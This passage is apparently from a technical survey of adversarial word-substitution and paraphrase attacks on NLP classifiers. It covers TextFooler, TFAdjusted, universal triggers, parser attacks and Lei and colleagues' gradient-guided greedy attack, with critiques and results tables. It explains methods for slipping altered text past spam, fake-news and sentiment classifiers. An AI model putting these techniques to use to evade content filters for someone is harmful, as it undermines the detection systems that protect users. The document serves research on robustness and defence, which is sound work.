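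The limit is also looser for predictable sentences. If a 20-word sentence starts with a perplexity of 40, its probability can fall by a factor of 1.5^20, or about 3,300. A fixed limit on the fall in probability, like the one Lei and colleagues use, avoids this problem but treats insertions and deletions unequally.

A masked language model can supply candidate substitutes as well as test them. *BAE* (2020) describes an attack that hides a word and takes BERT's most likely predictions as candidates. These tend to fit the grammar and context, but they may not preserve the hidden word's meaning because BERT predicts them without it, so the attack also filters them with a network that compares whole sentences. BERT-Attack, which also uses BERT's predictions, removes antonyms with a dictionary when the target classifies sentiment, according to *Semantic Stealth* (2024). A dictionary can reject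 "bad" as a substitute for "good", but it probably won't list "forgettable" as an antonym.

### Why insertions and deletions need other rules

A part-of-speech constraint compares an old word with a new one, so it can't check an insertion, which has no old word, or a deletion, which has no new one. *BAE* applies the constraint only to replacements. For insertions, it puts a mask next to an existing word and relies on BERT's predictions and the sentence comparison. Insertions alone reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to between 20 and 32 percent on four sentiment tasks.

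Insertion rules must take the neighbouring words into account. An adverb usually fits before an adjective, but the program must then check whether "a" or "an" is still correct. Whether a word can be deleted depends on the rest of the sentence. "Good" can be removed from "a good film" but not from "the film was good", and because it is the same adjective in both, a rule based only on word classes can't distinguish the two cases.

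Text length also matters when the test uses sentence probability. Suppose a language model gives each word in a five-word sentence a probability of 0.1, so the sentence's probability is 0.00001. Adding a sixth, equally probable word reduces this to 0.000001. A program that allows at most a fivefold fall would reject the insertion, although the perplexity is still 10. Deleting a word instead could raise the probability tenfold, which might hide the damage to the grammar. Perplexity is fairer here because it adjusts for length.

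None of these rules protects the meaning, so an attacker can still insert "not" or delete "never".

### Morris and colleagues' four classes

Grammar is one of four classes of constraint that Morris and colleagues distinguish. They illustrate each class by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" so that it violates the constraint.

| Class | What it requires | Violation |
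|---|---|---|
| Semantics | the same meaning | "winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | no new grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlap | few changed characters | "conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day" |
| Non-suspicion | no sign that anyone altered the text | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

A substitution can satisfy constraints on grammar and meaning but still not match the author's style. For example, "gonna" is grammatical enough and keeps the meaning of "going to", but Shakespeare never used it. Which constraints an attacker needs depends on the situation. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar, while someone distributing an illegal PDF may not need to hide the changes, because the readers know about them and don't mind.

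A word substitution can preserve a text's meaning and still change its correct label. This happens, for example, when a classifier separates modern from early modern English and an attack replaces "why" with "wherefore".

### Errors in the output of two attacks

Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, to check original texts and the versions altered by TextFooler and by the 2018 genetic-algorithm attack. LanguageTool has thousands of rules for English, and it also uses statistics to find unusual word sequences and a language model to find commonly confused words.

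LanguageTool found 39 percent more errors in the altered texts than in the originals. The count rose in 50 percent of the texts altered by TextFooler and in 32 percent of those altered by the genetic algorithm. The 39 percent rise understates the problem, because the originals already contained many errors, or at least many things LanguageTool counted as errors. Some kinds of error were rare in the originals but common in the altered texts. The table shows how often these occurred in 3,115 pairs of texts.

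| Error | Example | In originals | In altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after words like "can't" | "i can't compares" | 25 | 328 |
| "A" before a plural | "a grates, lanky flick" | 20 | 294 |
| Wrong verb form after "to" | "want to knew" | 2 | 123 |
| Missing auxiliary verb | "we wanting" | 3 | 112 |
| Wrong verb form after "they" | "they does" | 7 | 78 |
| Noun straight after a pronoun | "it game" | 6 | 73 |
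| No main verb after an auxiliary | "we can appreciative it" | 4 | 46 |

Together these errors rose almost sixteenfold, from 67 to 1,054. Most involve number or verb form, which matching broad word classes can't detect. People rarely make such mistakes, so the errors could also reveal the attack.

Human judges also found problems with the meaning. Morris and colleagues recruited them on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and collected ten ratings for each text. Judges rated their agreement, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm 2.70, both below the 4 that Morris and colleagues required.

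They chose this wording because earlier studies had often asked how "similar" two texts were. People tend to call two sentences similar if most of their words match, even when one changed word reverses the meaning.

In another test, judges saw a mixture of original and TextFooler-altered film reviews and guessed which were altered. They were right 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They recognised 57 percent of the altered reviews and wrongly suspected 18.6 percent of the originals.

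### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which searches the same way as TextFooler but has stricter constraints. They set two of its thresholds with the help of human judges.

Judges saw pairs of words and rated whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Morris and colleagues grouped the ratings by the cosine similarity of the words' counter-fitted vectors and set the minimum at 0.9, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler. For vectors of length one, this higher minimum reduces the maximum straight-line distance from 1 to 0.45.

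They then generated texts using five thresholds for sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, as measured by a version of BERT trained to compare sentences. Judges rated 100 texts at each threshold, and at 0.98 they agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning. The third constraint was that LanguageTool find no new errors.

The two attacks targeted BERT on five datasets, including MNLI, which consists of sentence pairs like SNLI's.

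| | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Texts with new grammar errors, TextFooler | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% | 26.7% | 20.1% |
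| Texts with new grammar errors, TFAdjusted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Attack success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The altered texts were better, and judges were now right only 58.8 percent of the time about which film reviews had been altered. But the zeros in the last row are weak evidence of good grammar, because LanguageTool both filtered the texts and counted the errors. Errors it doesn't recognise, including some wrong verb forms, pass the filter and aren't counted. The short film reviews were also in lower case with punctuation split off, which makes them harder for the checker to analyse.

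One of TFAdjusted's successful attacks changed "film" to "films" in "skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and the classifier switched from negative to positive. An agreement test would have rejected the change from singular to plural, even though the sentence is still grammatical because "the" goes with both.

In another review, TextFooler changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", while TFAdjusted changed it to "clever traits". Both changes flipped BERT's label, but BERT had been only 60.8 percent confident in its original label. Morris and colleagues selected ten reviews at random, and TFAdjusted succeeded only on this one.

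To find out which constraint mattered most, they removed one at a time:

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% |

Removing the grammar checker hardly changed the success rate because the other two constraints had already excluded most substitutes, including most of the ungrammatical ones. The checker would have had far more substitutes to reject under TextFooler's looser limits, so the result doesn't show that grammar is easy to preserve.

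The strict limit on word similarity probably rejects good texts as well. Judges rated the word pairs without seeing them in a sentence, and some words are interchangeable only in certain contexts. The judges also disagreed a lot, with an average of only 5.6 out of ten picking the most common rating even for texts at the chosen sentence limit. The low success rates therefore show that this attack finds few adversarial texts under these rules, but the rules may exclude others.

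TFAdjusted also produces few examples for adversarial training. From 9,595 training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 altered texts and TFAdjusted 825. Adding TextFooler's texts to the training data slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither set made the classifier significantly more robust when Morris and colleagues averaged the results over five training runs.

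### Comparing attacks with different constraints

A higher success rate can come from a better search or from looser constraints. Jin and colleagues reported a higher rate for TextFooler than for the genetic algorithm, but TextFooler accepted replacement words with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic algorithm required at least 0.75. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, the genetic algorithm did slightly better. With TFAdjusted's constraints, it succeeded on 12.0 percent of short film reviews, compared with 10.6 percent for TextFooler's search. However, the genetic algorithm needed 4,432 queries per text, while TextFooler's search needed 27.

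Changing the search therefore changed the success rate by 1.4 points under the strict constraints and 3.9 under the loose ones, while changing the constraints changed it by more than 80 points for either search. If two papers use different constraints, a gap of ten or twenty points between their success rates is almost no evidence of which search is better.

Running every attack under the same rules solves this problem. Berger and colleagues did so twice, once without constraints and once with three: a cosine similarity of 0.9 between words, a BERTScore of 0.9 between sentences, and the same part of speech. They also tried two formulas for the attack's objective and found no difference between them. Reporting results at several thresholds would be better still, because a search that does well with thousands of candidates may have no advantage when there are only a few.

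### Preserving a syntax tree

Sometimes the label is the sentence's grammatical structure. A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, forming a tree. In "Boeing received a contract", "Boeing" depends on "received" as its subject and "contract" depends on it as its object. An attack on a parser succeeds if it alters the sentence without changing the correct tree and the parser then gets the tree wrong.

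Under a dependency constraint, a substitute must have the same grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence as the word it replaces. In "interesting film", "awful" can replace "interesting" because both adjectives depend on "film" in the same way. "Art" can't, because a noun that modifies another noun has a different relation to it.

Wang and colleagues collected candidate replacements from BERT, counter-fitted word vectors, HowNet and WordNet, then filtered them in four ways. They also did not replace pronouns, articles, conjunctions or numerals, and changed at most 15 percent of the words. The table shows the results as they added the filters one by one.

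| Filters | Success rate | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89% | 326 |
| + cosine similarity of at least 0.7 | 75% | 287 |
| + grammar checker | 71% | 255 |
| + limit on perplexity | 44% | 140 |

With the part-of-speech constraint alone, the sentences had an average perplexity of 128, more than twice that of the originals. The last filter, which used the 2019 language model GPT-2 to reject unlikely sentences, reduced perplexity the most, partly because GPT-2 was also used to calculate the averages.

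Human judgements provide better evidence. Three postgraduates who worked on parsing compared sentences from the newer, stricter attack with those of Zheng and colleagues, who had taken all their substitutes from BERT. The postgraduates preferred the stricter attack's sentences for fluency in 80 cases out of 100. The stricter attack succeeded on 44 percent of sentences, compared with 51 percent for Zheng and colleagues' attack.

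The seven-point loss is small compared with TFAdjusted's losses, but the two attacks have different criteria for success. An attack on a parser succeeds if it lowers the accuracy on a sentence at all, so one wrong link is enough, while an attack on a classifier has to change the label of the whole text.

The postgraduates also found that 15 of 100 altered sentences no longer had the original structure. None of the four filters compares parse trees. An automatic check would require a parser, and the attack assumes that parsers make mistakes on such sentences. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models* (2020) describes an attack that uses two reference parsers alongside the target parser. If the reference parsers agree on a tree and the target produces a different one, the target is probably wrong, though all three could share a weakness.

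BERT proposed an average of 28.6 candidates per word, but only 1.9 percent passed the filtering, compared with 10 percent of those from the counter-fitted vectors. Wang and colleagues concluded that BERT's candidates were of lower quality. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the similarity filter used the same counter-fitted vectors that had produced the other candidates. BERT may have proposed many words that fit the sentence but weren't synonyms, and an attack on a parser doesn't strictly need synonyms.

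Some of the attacks succeeded more because of unfamiliar words than because of difficult grammar. In a test that also counted links with the wrong label, the attack succeeded on 55.3 percent of sentences against one parser. The rate fell to 45.5 percent when Wang and colleagues allowed only words from the parser's training data. Retraining on altered sentences reduced it to 38.5 percent and barely affected accuracy on ordinary sentences.

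### Grammatical phrases that work on any text

Other attacks search once for a phrase and then insert it into every text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) called such phrases universal triggers in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. Song, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* that these triggers are often ungrammatical and easy to spot. They used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct texts, to find triggers closer to natural English.

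Arockiaraj, in *Sensible Universal Adversarial Triggers*, combined a part-of-speech filter with a penalty on perplexity. The filter accepts only three-word phrases with a common pattern, such as adverb, adjective, noun. Among these, the search looks for the phrase with the highest value of

classifier loss − 0.00005 × perplexity

so a rise of 20,000 in perplexity cancels out a gain of 1 in the loss. Perplexities ran as high as 100,000, because short, odd phrases are extremely unlikely.

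The paper was published in 2026, but its experiments are older, so they are not evidence about the classifiers of 2026. Arockiaraj had already posted the same results on a project page, and the paper cites nothing newer than 2021.

The new method's best triggers reduced accuracy on positive film reviews from 91 to 4 percent and on negative ones from 89 to 12 percent. Its trigger for negative reviews was "wondrously radiant vitality". A rerun of Wallace and colleagues' method had reduced accuracy on those reviews to 9 percent with "vividly thought-provoking captivating", which lacks a noun, so the more grammatical trigger was only slightly less effective.

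But the phrases are full of opinion. One of the triggers for positive reviews was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". If a review begins with those words and then praises the film, a reader could reasonably call it mixed or even negative, so it is doubtful whether the result is an adversarial text. The filter and the penalty also apply only to the phrase, not to its connection with the review, so when the phrase is placed before a review that begins "like leon, it's frustrating and still oddly likable", it becomes an insult to *Leon*.

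### Hard limits or soft penalties

Researchers disagree about whether to reject texts that break a rule or only penalise them. Morris and colleagues favour strict limits and conclude that classifiers are relatively robust to synonym substitution when the altered texts must be valid. The attack in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* uses penalties instead. Unlike a penalty, a pass-or-fail rule has no useful gradient, so a gradient-based search can't use it to find small changes that bring a text closer to passing.

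A penalty also avoids arbitrary cut-offs, but a large enough gain can outweigh it. Suppose an attack has three candidates and subtracts 0.01 from each one's score for every point of perplexity it adds.

| Candidate | Gain in classifier loss | Rise in perplexity | Within a limit of 20? | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 19 | yes | −0.09 |
| B | 3.0 | 21 | no | 2.79 |
| C | 5.0 | 200 | no | 3.00 |

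The hard limit leaves only A, which barely affects the classifier, and rejects B for exceeding the limit by one point. The penalty ranks B above A, but it ranks C highest, and C is probably nonsense. Raising the penalty to 0.02 would put B ahead of C here, but another text might need a different value.

Waghela, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation*, also use a penalty. Their objective is the classifier's loss plus λ times the squared distance between the vectors of the original and altered texts. They want a high loss and a small distance, so one of the two terms should have a minus sign. Maximising the objective as printed would reward changes in meaning, and minimising it would lower the classifier's loss. The refinement loop, as they describe it, simply runs until the label changes.

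The attack lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9 to 7.4 percent by changing 2.7 percent of the words, while an earlier BERT-based attack left it at 11.4 percent and changed 4.4 percent. The method has no part-of-speech constraint or grammar checker. It assesses readability with the Flesch-Kincaid score, which depends only on sentence length and syllables per word, so "an dull film" scores as easier to read than "an interesting film" despite the grammatical error.

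An attacker can also combine the two approaches by using a penalty during the search and applying a hard limit to the finished text. The search still has a gradient to follow and can pass through ungrammatical versions on the way to a valid one. If the search ends at candidate C, the attack counts as a failure.

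## Combining gradients, distance limits and a language model

Lei and colleagues also used hard limits, but applied them before the search instead of to the finished text. Their attack discards substitutes that are too far from the original by Word Mover's Distance (WMD) or too improbable under a language model, then uses the gradient to search among the rest. It paraphrases whole sentences as well as replacing words. They presented it in April 2019 at SysML, a conference on machine-learning systems, together with a theory of when greedy search comes close to the best possible attack.

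### The problem to solve

Suppose each word in a text has up to 15 substitutes. A list of numbers, l, with one entry per word, then describes any altered version. An entry of 0 keeps the word, and an entry from 1 to 15 picks a substitute. The attacker wants to

maximise C(l), with at most m entries of l different from 0

where C(l) is the probability that the classifier gives the target label, the wrong label the attacker is aiming for. In a 100-word review with m = 20, there are about 10^44 ways to change exactly 20 words.

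Lei and colleagues restate this as the problem of choosing which words to change. For any set S of words, f(S) is the highest probability the attacker can reach by changing only words in S. The task is to find the set of at most m words with the highest f(S).

They show that the problem is NP-hard: a fast method that solved every case would also solve many famous problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof uses one of these, subset sum, which asks whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. With 3, 5, 10 and 14, for example, the only way to make 17 is 3 + 14. To turn this into an attack, give each of four words one of the numbers as its vector, and give each a single substitute with the value zero. If the classifier is most confident when the values in the text add up to 17, the best attack keeps the words worth 3 and 14 and replaces the others. (The printed proof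 maximises the distance from the target instead of minimising it, which would be easy and is presumably a slip.)

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and some classifiers are easy to attack. If a classifier adds up a score for each word, the attacker can find the best substitute for every word separately and then make the m most useful swaps. For any smooth classifier, the gradient approximates these scores. Lei and colleagues place Gong and colleagues' method in this category, although scoring each available substitute with the gradient is closer to HotFlip. They expect the approximation to be poor, because synonyms can have vectors that are far apart and the gradient describes the classifier only near the original word's vector.

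### Diminishing returns

Greedy search doesn't need the classifier to be smooth. It works well if each change helps less when the attacker has already made others. Formally, for any set X contained in a larger set Y, and any word w outside Y,

f(X ∪ {w}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {w}) − f(Y)

A function with this property is called submodular.

Suppose each adjective in the phrase "a gentle, quiet, sweet film" has one substitute: "soft" for "gentle", "slow" for "quiet" and "sugary" for "sweet". The classifier has two filters, one for complaints about pace and one for complaints about sentimentality. Each filter outputs its strongest response to any single word, and the classifier adds the two outputs to get a score for "negative".

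| Words replaced | Pace filter | Sentimentality filter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gentle | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| quiet | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| sweet | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| gentle, quiet | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| gentle, sweet | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| quiet, sweet | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| all three | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Replacing "quiet" raises the original phrase's score by 0.35, but by only 0.15 once "gentle" has changed, because "soft" has already triggered the pace filter. If the attacker may change two words, greedy search replaces "gentle" first because it has the largest effect by itself, and ends at 0.55. The best pair, "quiet" and "sweet", reaches 0.70, so greedy search gets 79 percent of the possible gain.

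On a submodular function, greedy search always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible gain. Suppose the best m words would together gain G. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least G, so at least one of them gains G/m or more. Greedy search takes the word with the largest gain, so its first step closes at least 1/m of the gap to G. The same reasoning applies to the gap that remains, so after m steps at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original gap is left. That fraction is a quarter for two words and rises towards 1/e, or about 37 percent, as m grows. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this bound in 1978, and Lei and colleagues applied it to attacks on text.

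### Which networks have this property

Lei and colleagues give proofs for two kinds of simplified network. One is a convolutional network like the one in the example, in which each filter reads a window of neighbouring words and passes on only its strongest response. The proof requires four conditions:

- The windows don't overlap.
- The final layer has no negative weights.
- Every substitute raises the response of every filter, or at least doesn't lower it.
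- The network has no dropout (which randomly switches off parts of a network) and no softmax (the last step, which turns scores into probabilities).

Even these conditions are too weak. Suppose a filter takes two words at a time, adds up their contributions, subtracts 1 and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. If two substitutes in the same window contribute 1 each, replacing either word alone leaves the output at 0, but replacing both raises it to 1. The second replacement therefore raises the output more than the first, although the network meets all four conditions.

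Returns can also increase with one-word windows if a word has several substitutes. Suppose replacing "gentle" with "soft" raises the pace and sentimentality filters by 0.3 each, while replacing it with "thin" raises a third filter by 0.3. Replacing "quiet" with "slow" raises only the pace filter by 0.3, and replacing "sweet" with "sugary" raises only the sentimentality filter by 0.3. Once "gentle" has changed, changing "sweet" adds nothing, and the score stays at 0.6. But if "quiet" has also changed, changing "sweet" adds 0.3, because the attacker can now switch from "soft" to "thin". The proof is sound for one-word windows and one substitute per word, but the attack allows 15 substitutes.

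The other network is recurrent, with a single number as its memory. The theorem requires it to have positive weights and an activation function that never decreases and whose slope never increases. The theorem is correct, but the common activation functions don't meet the slope condition. ReLU's slope increases at zero, and the slopes of tanh and the sigmoid decrease only for positive inputs.

Neither result covers the networks that Lei and colleagues attacked, a convolutional network with three-word windows and an LSTM with 512 hidden nodes. Real classifiers can easily have increasing returns. In the earlier example of "good great film", deleting "good" or "great" alone didn't lower the confidence, but deleting both lowered it sharply, so a greedy search would have no basis for starting with either word.

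The guarantee also covers only the target label's score, so greedy search may not change the label even when the best attack would. Suppose the score starts at −3, a probability of 0.05, and the best attack would raise it to 1, a probability of 0.73. Greedy search is sure to achieve at least 63 percent of that gain, which would bring the score to −0.47 and the probability to 0.38.

### The attack step by step

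1. Split the text into sentences and collect up to 15 paraphrases of each, using a network trained to paraphrase. Discard those too far from the original by WMD.
2. Substitute the paraphrases that most raise the target label's probability. Stop when the probability reaches 0.7 or when a fifth of the sentences have changed (three fifths for emails).
3. If the probability is still below 0.7, collect up to 15 substitutes for each word from the Paragram vectors. Discard those that are too far away or that change the text's probability too much according to a language model.
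4. Compute the gradient and pick the five words with the longest gradient vectors.
5. Try combinations of substitutes for these five words, with the option of leaving any of them unchanged, and keep the best.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the probability reaches 0.7 or a fifth of the words have changed.

The attack doesn't use the gradient when paraphrasing sentences because a paraphrase usually has a different number of words, so the gradient for the tenth word of the old sentence may not apply to the tenth word of the new one.

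For word substitutions, Lei and colleagues borrowed the Gauss-Southwell rule from numerical optimisation. For methods that adjust one variable at a time, the rule picks the variable with the largest gradient, which provably makes faster progress than picking at random. The proof is for continuous variables, so it only suggests the rule should also work on words. A large gradient doesn't guarantee that any of the 15 substitutes lies in a useful direction.

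Recomputing the gradient in every round is an advantage over attacks like TextFooler, which rank the words once and keep that order. But the printed procedure can loop forever. If no combination improves on the current text, the text stays the same and the next round picks the same five words, so a working program needs another stopping rule.

Later attacks also combined gradients with greedy search. One from 2021, listed on the *TextAttack* library's PyPI page, ranks words by gradient and then replaces them greedily. Unlike Lei and colleagues' attack, it requires each substitute to be the same part of speech as the original word.

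### A million combinations

Each word can stay the same or take one of 15 substitutes, so five words give 16^5, or 1,048,576, possible texts. The procedure as printed builds all of them in every round and picks the best, and the paper's appendix doesn't explain how to avoid this.

The attack can't have tried all the combinations, because it took an average of 0.05 seconds on a Yelp review and 0.31 seconds on a news article, far too little time to run a neural network a million times. The conference slides by Lei and colleagues describe a "greedy search over the replacements" for the selected words. This probably means the program picks the best substitute for the first word, keeps it, and goes on to the next, which takes at most 75 trials per round. The filters may also have left most words with far fewer than 15 substitutes. With two each, there would be only 243 combinations.

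It matters which explanation is right, because Lei and colleagues present the joint effect of several replacements as an advantage of their method. A full search would find two substitutes that work only together, but a greedy search within the five words would usually miss them, as an ordinary greedy search does.

### Two unclear limits

The paper contradicts itself about both filters. The procedure accepts a substitute if its Word Mover's Distance (WMD) from the original is at most 0.75. But a footnote describes 0.75 as a "WMD similarity" from the spaCy library, on a scale where 1 means identical. If the footnote is right, the program should accept values of at least 0.75, and the printed rule would discard the closest paraphrases and keep the worst.

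SpaCy's own similarity score is a cosine, so the footnote may refer to an add-on such as src-d's *wmd-relax*, which makes spaCy's "similarity" command calculate WMD. Lei and colleagues may have used something else, but when the same command can return either measure, it is easy to misname the one used.

The confusion may make little difference for single words. If the vectors have length one, a distance of 0.75 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.72, close to the 0.75 in the footnote. It matters more for sentences, although neither limit is strict. In a 12-word sentence, a WMD limit of 0.75 would let an attacker replace six words with completely unrelated ones, while a minimum of 0.75 for spaCy's usual similarity score would allow three such replacements.

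The language-model limit appears in two forms:

|P(x) − P(x′)| ≤ 2

|ln P(x) − ln P(x′)| ≤ 2

Here P(x) is the probability of the original text and P(x′) is the probability of the altered text. The version without logarithms can't be right, because two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so the filter would accept every swap. With logarithms, the filter accepts a swap only if it makes the text at most e² (about 7.4) times more or less likely. It would therefore reject some swaps that improve the writing.

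The attack checks each substitute with all the other words unchanged and never checks the finished text, so substitutes that each fit the original may not fit together. If 20 swaps each make the text 7.4 times less likely and their effects multiply, the result is about 10^17 times less likely than the original. The attack used no language-model limit on the emails, because they contained so many corrupted words that the model was useless.

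### Accuracy after the attack

Lei and colleagues attacked classifiers for three tasks. The news dataset has 6,336 articles, half of them fake, and the email dataset has 75,419 messages, about two thirds of them spam. The third task was to separate one-star Yelp reviews from five-star ones. (The anonymous submission, *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, describes the classes as one or two stars and three or four, which would be a harder task.)

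For comparison, they reimplemented a greedy attack that Kuleshov and colleagues proposed in 2018. This version used the same word substitutes as their own attack but no paraphrased sentences, and it could change up to half the words rather than a fifth.

| Dataset and classifier | Before attack | Sentences and words | Greedy, words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, convolutional | 93.1% | 35.4% | 70.5% |
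| News, LSTM | 93.3% | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| Emails, convolutional | 99.1% | 48.6% | 63.5% |
| Emails, LSTM | 99.7% | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| Yelp, convolutional | 93.6% | 23.1% | 41.2% |
| Yelp, LSTM | 96.4% | 30.0% | 29.2% |

The combined attack did better in five of the six cases. It did slightly worse than the reimplementation against the LSTM on Yelp. Kuleshov and colleagues had reported an accuracy of 24.0 percent after their own attack in that case. The combined attack's advantage is much larger against the convolutional network than against the LSTM.

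Lei and colleagues emphasise that their attack needs fewer word replacements, but they don't count the words in a paraphrased sentence towards their limit of a fifth of the text. One Yelp review said that a dog groomer was "cheaper than some of the big name conglomerates out there". The attack paraphrased this as "cheaper than some of the big names below", which the paper counts as one changed sentence and no changed words. The LSTM's prediction went from 100 percent positive to 100 percent negative.

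This is a good adversarial text. "Below" is odd, but the sentence still praises the price, and the rest of the long review is unchanged. Other paraphrases are worse. In a message to a programming mailing list, "consult", followed by the author and title of a book, became "contact", so the sender seems to be telling readers to get in touch with the author. In another email, "I can build" became "you are able to build". In a fake news article, "began" became "has begun", which introduced an agreement error ("Phoenix police has begun"). These examples don't support the claim that sentence paraphrases "almost perfectly preserve the original meaning".

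Paraphrasing sentences makes the attack stronger. On Yelp, changing 10 percent of the words fooled the LSTM on only about 5 percent of reviews. When the attack could first paraphrase up to 60 percent of the sentences, the success rate rose to almost 60 percent. This paraphrasing limit is three times the one in the main experiment, and changing that many sentences is closer to rewriting the review than to changing a few words.

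### The search on words alone

To test the search by itself, Lei and colleagues turned off sentence paraphrasing and gave three methods the same substitutes. The table shows success rates against the convolutional network when each method could replace at most 5 or 20 percent of the words. The gradient method is their version of Gong and colleagues' approach. Times are in seconds per text at the 20 percent limit.

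| Dataset | Method | 5% of words | 20% of words | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | plain greedy | 26.2% | 28.4% | 1.46 |
| News | gradient | 9.9% | 12.8% | 0.21 |
| News | gradient-guided greedy | 39.7% | 45.4% | 0.31 |
| Emails | plain greedy | 5.1% | 24.9% | 0.33 |
| Emails | gradient | 0.9% | 3.4% | 0.05 |
| Emails | gradient-guided greedy | 12.9% | 45.3% | 0.09 |
| Yelp | plain greedy | 12.7% | 45.0% | 0.21 |
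| Yelp | gradient | 4.2% | 9.1% | 0.03 |
| Yelp | gradient-guided greedy | 20.7% | 55.9% | 0.05 |

The guided search is faster, as expected, because it tries substitutes for only five words per round instead of every word in the text. Its higher success rate is much more surprising, because plain greedy search considers every swap that the guided search does and many more, and always takes the best one.

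Lei and colleagues attribute part of the difference to dropout. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, but this network kept it on at 5 percent, so its output varied randomly each time it processed a text. Changing one word may affect the output less than this noise does, while the effect of changing five at once is easier to detect. Plain greedy search would then often pick a swap that scored well only by chance. This explanation fits the result on news articles, where allowing greedy search four times as many changes raised its success rate by only 2.2 points.

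The comparison therefore shows that the guided search copes better with a noisy classifier. Against a classifier without dropout, it would probably keep its speed but lose some of its lead in success rate. A rerun with dropout switched off would have shown whether this is true.

The gradient method's rates are very low partly because the rules limited it to at most 15 words per position, whereas Gong and colleagues' original attack could choose from 2.2 million. The comparison still supports the view that gradients are more useful for choosing where to make a change than for predicting its effect.

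### Five readers

Five people read 60 texts, half original and half altered. They labeled each text by majority vote and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a human had written it.

| | News | Emails | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, original | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Correct label, altered | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Written by a human, original | 3.06 | 3.23 | 1.93 |
| Written by a human, altered | 3.13 | 3.10 | 2.10 |

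Lei and colleagues concluded that readers did about equally well on original and altered texts. That is true for emails and Yelp reviews, but on news articles accuracy fell from 70 percent for the originals to 50 percent for the altered articles, no better than guessing. If the 60 texts were divided evenly among the datasets, that drop is a difference of two articles out of ten, which could easily be chance.

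The main problem with the news task is that readers often can't tell real news from fake by reading an article, so they had trouble even with the originals. A larger sample would not have fixed this. The classifier's 93 percent accuracy must come partly from clues that people don't notice or don't trust. As with the tweets labelled by gender, readers couldn't reliably label the original texts, so their judgments can't reliably show whether the altered texts kept their labels. This makes the attack's most impressive result, the LSTM's 16.5 percent accuracy on altered news, the hardest to interpret.

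The ratings of human authorship are equally weak evidence. Real people wrote the original Yelp reviews, yet readers gave them an average of 1.93 out of 5. Since these readers thought genuine reviews were probably machine-written, their ratings are little help in judging whether the altered ones look natural.

### Retraining

Lei and colleagues also altered a random fifth of the training texts, added them to the training data with their correct labels and retrained the classifiers.

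| Dataset and classifier | Original texts, before → after retraining | Altered texts, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| News, convolutional | 93.1% → 93.8% | 35.4% → 40.0% |
| News, LSTM | 93.3% → 94.5% | 16.5% → 32.7% |
| Emails, convolutional | 99.1% → 99.2% | 48.6% → 54.2% |
| Emails, LSTM | 99.7% → 99.5% | 31.1% → 50.1% |
| Yelp, convolutional | 93.6% → 94.9% | 23.1% → 44.4% |
| Yelp, LSTM | 96.4% → 97.3% | 30.0% → 46.7% |

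Retraining made every classifier 5 to 21 percentage points more robust and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary texts. But the attack still succeeded on about half the texts or more.

These gains look small next to Samanta and Mehta's, but Lei and colleagues seem to have generated new adversarial texts to attack the retrained classifiers. Their paper doesn't describe this step, but accuracies would probably have been much higher if they had reused the texts aimed at the old classifiers.

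## Whether readers accept the altered texts

Studies of altered texts have asked readers different questions. Lei and colleagues asked five people to label the texts and say whether a human had written them. Liang and colleagues asked students to categorize the texts and point out any suspicious passages. Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. Papers often merge four separate questions: whether a reader would still give the original label, whether the meaning is the same, whether the text is grammatical, and whether it looks altered.

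The answers can differ even for a single sentence, such as "it was one of the dullest movies I've ever seen".

| Change | Same label? | Same meaning? | Grammatical? | Looks altered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dullest" to "dreariest" | yes | yes | yes | no |
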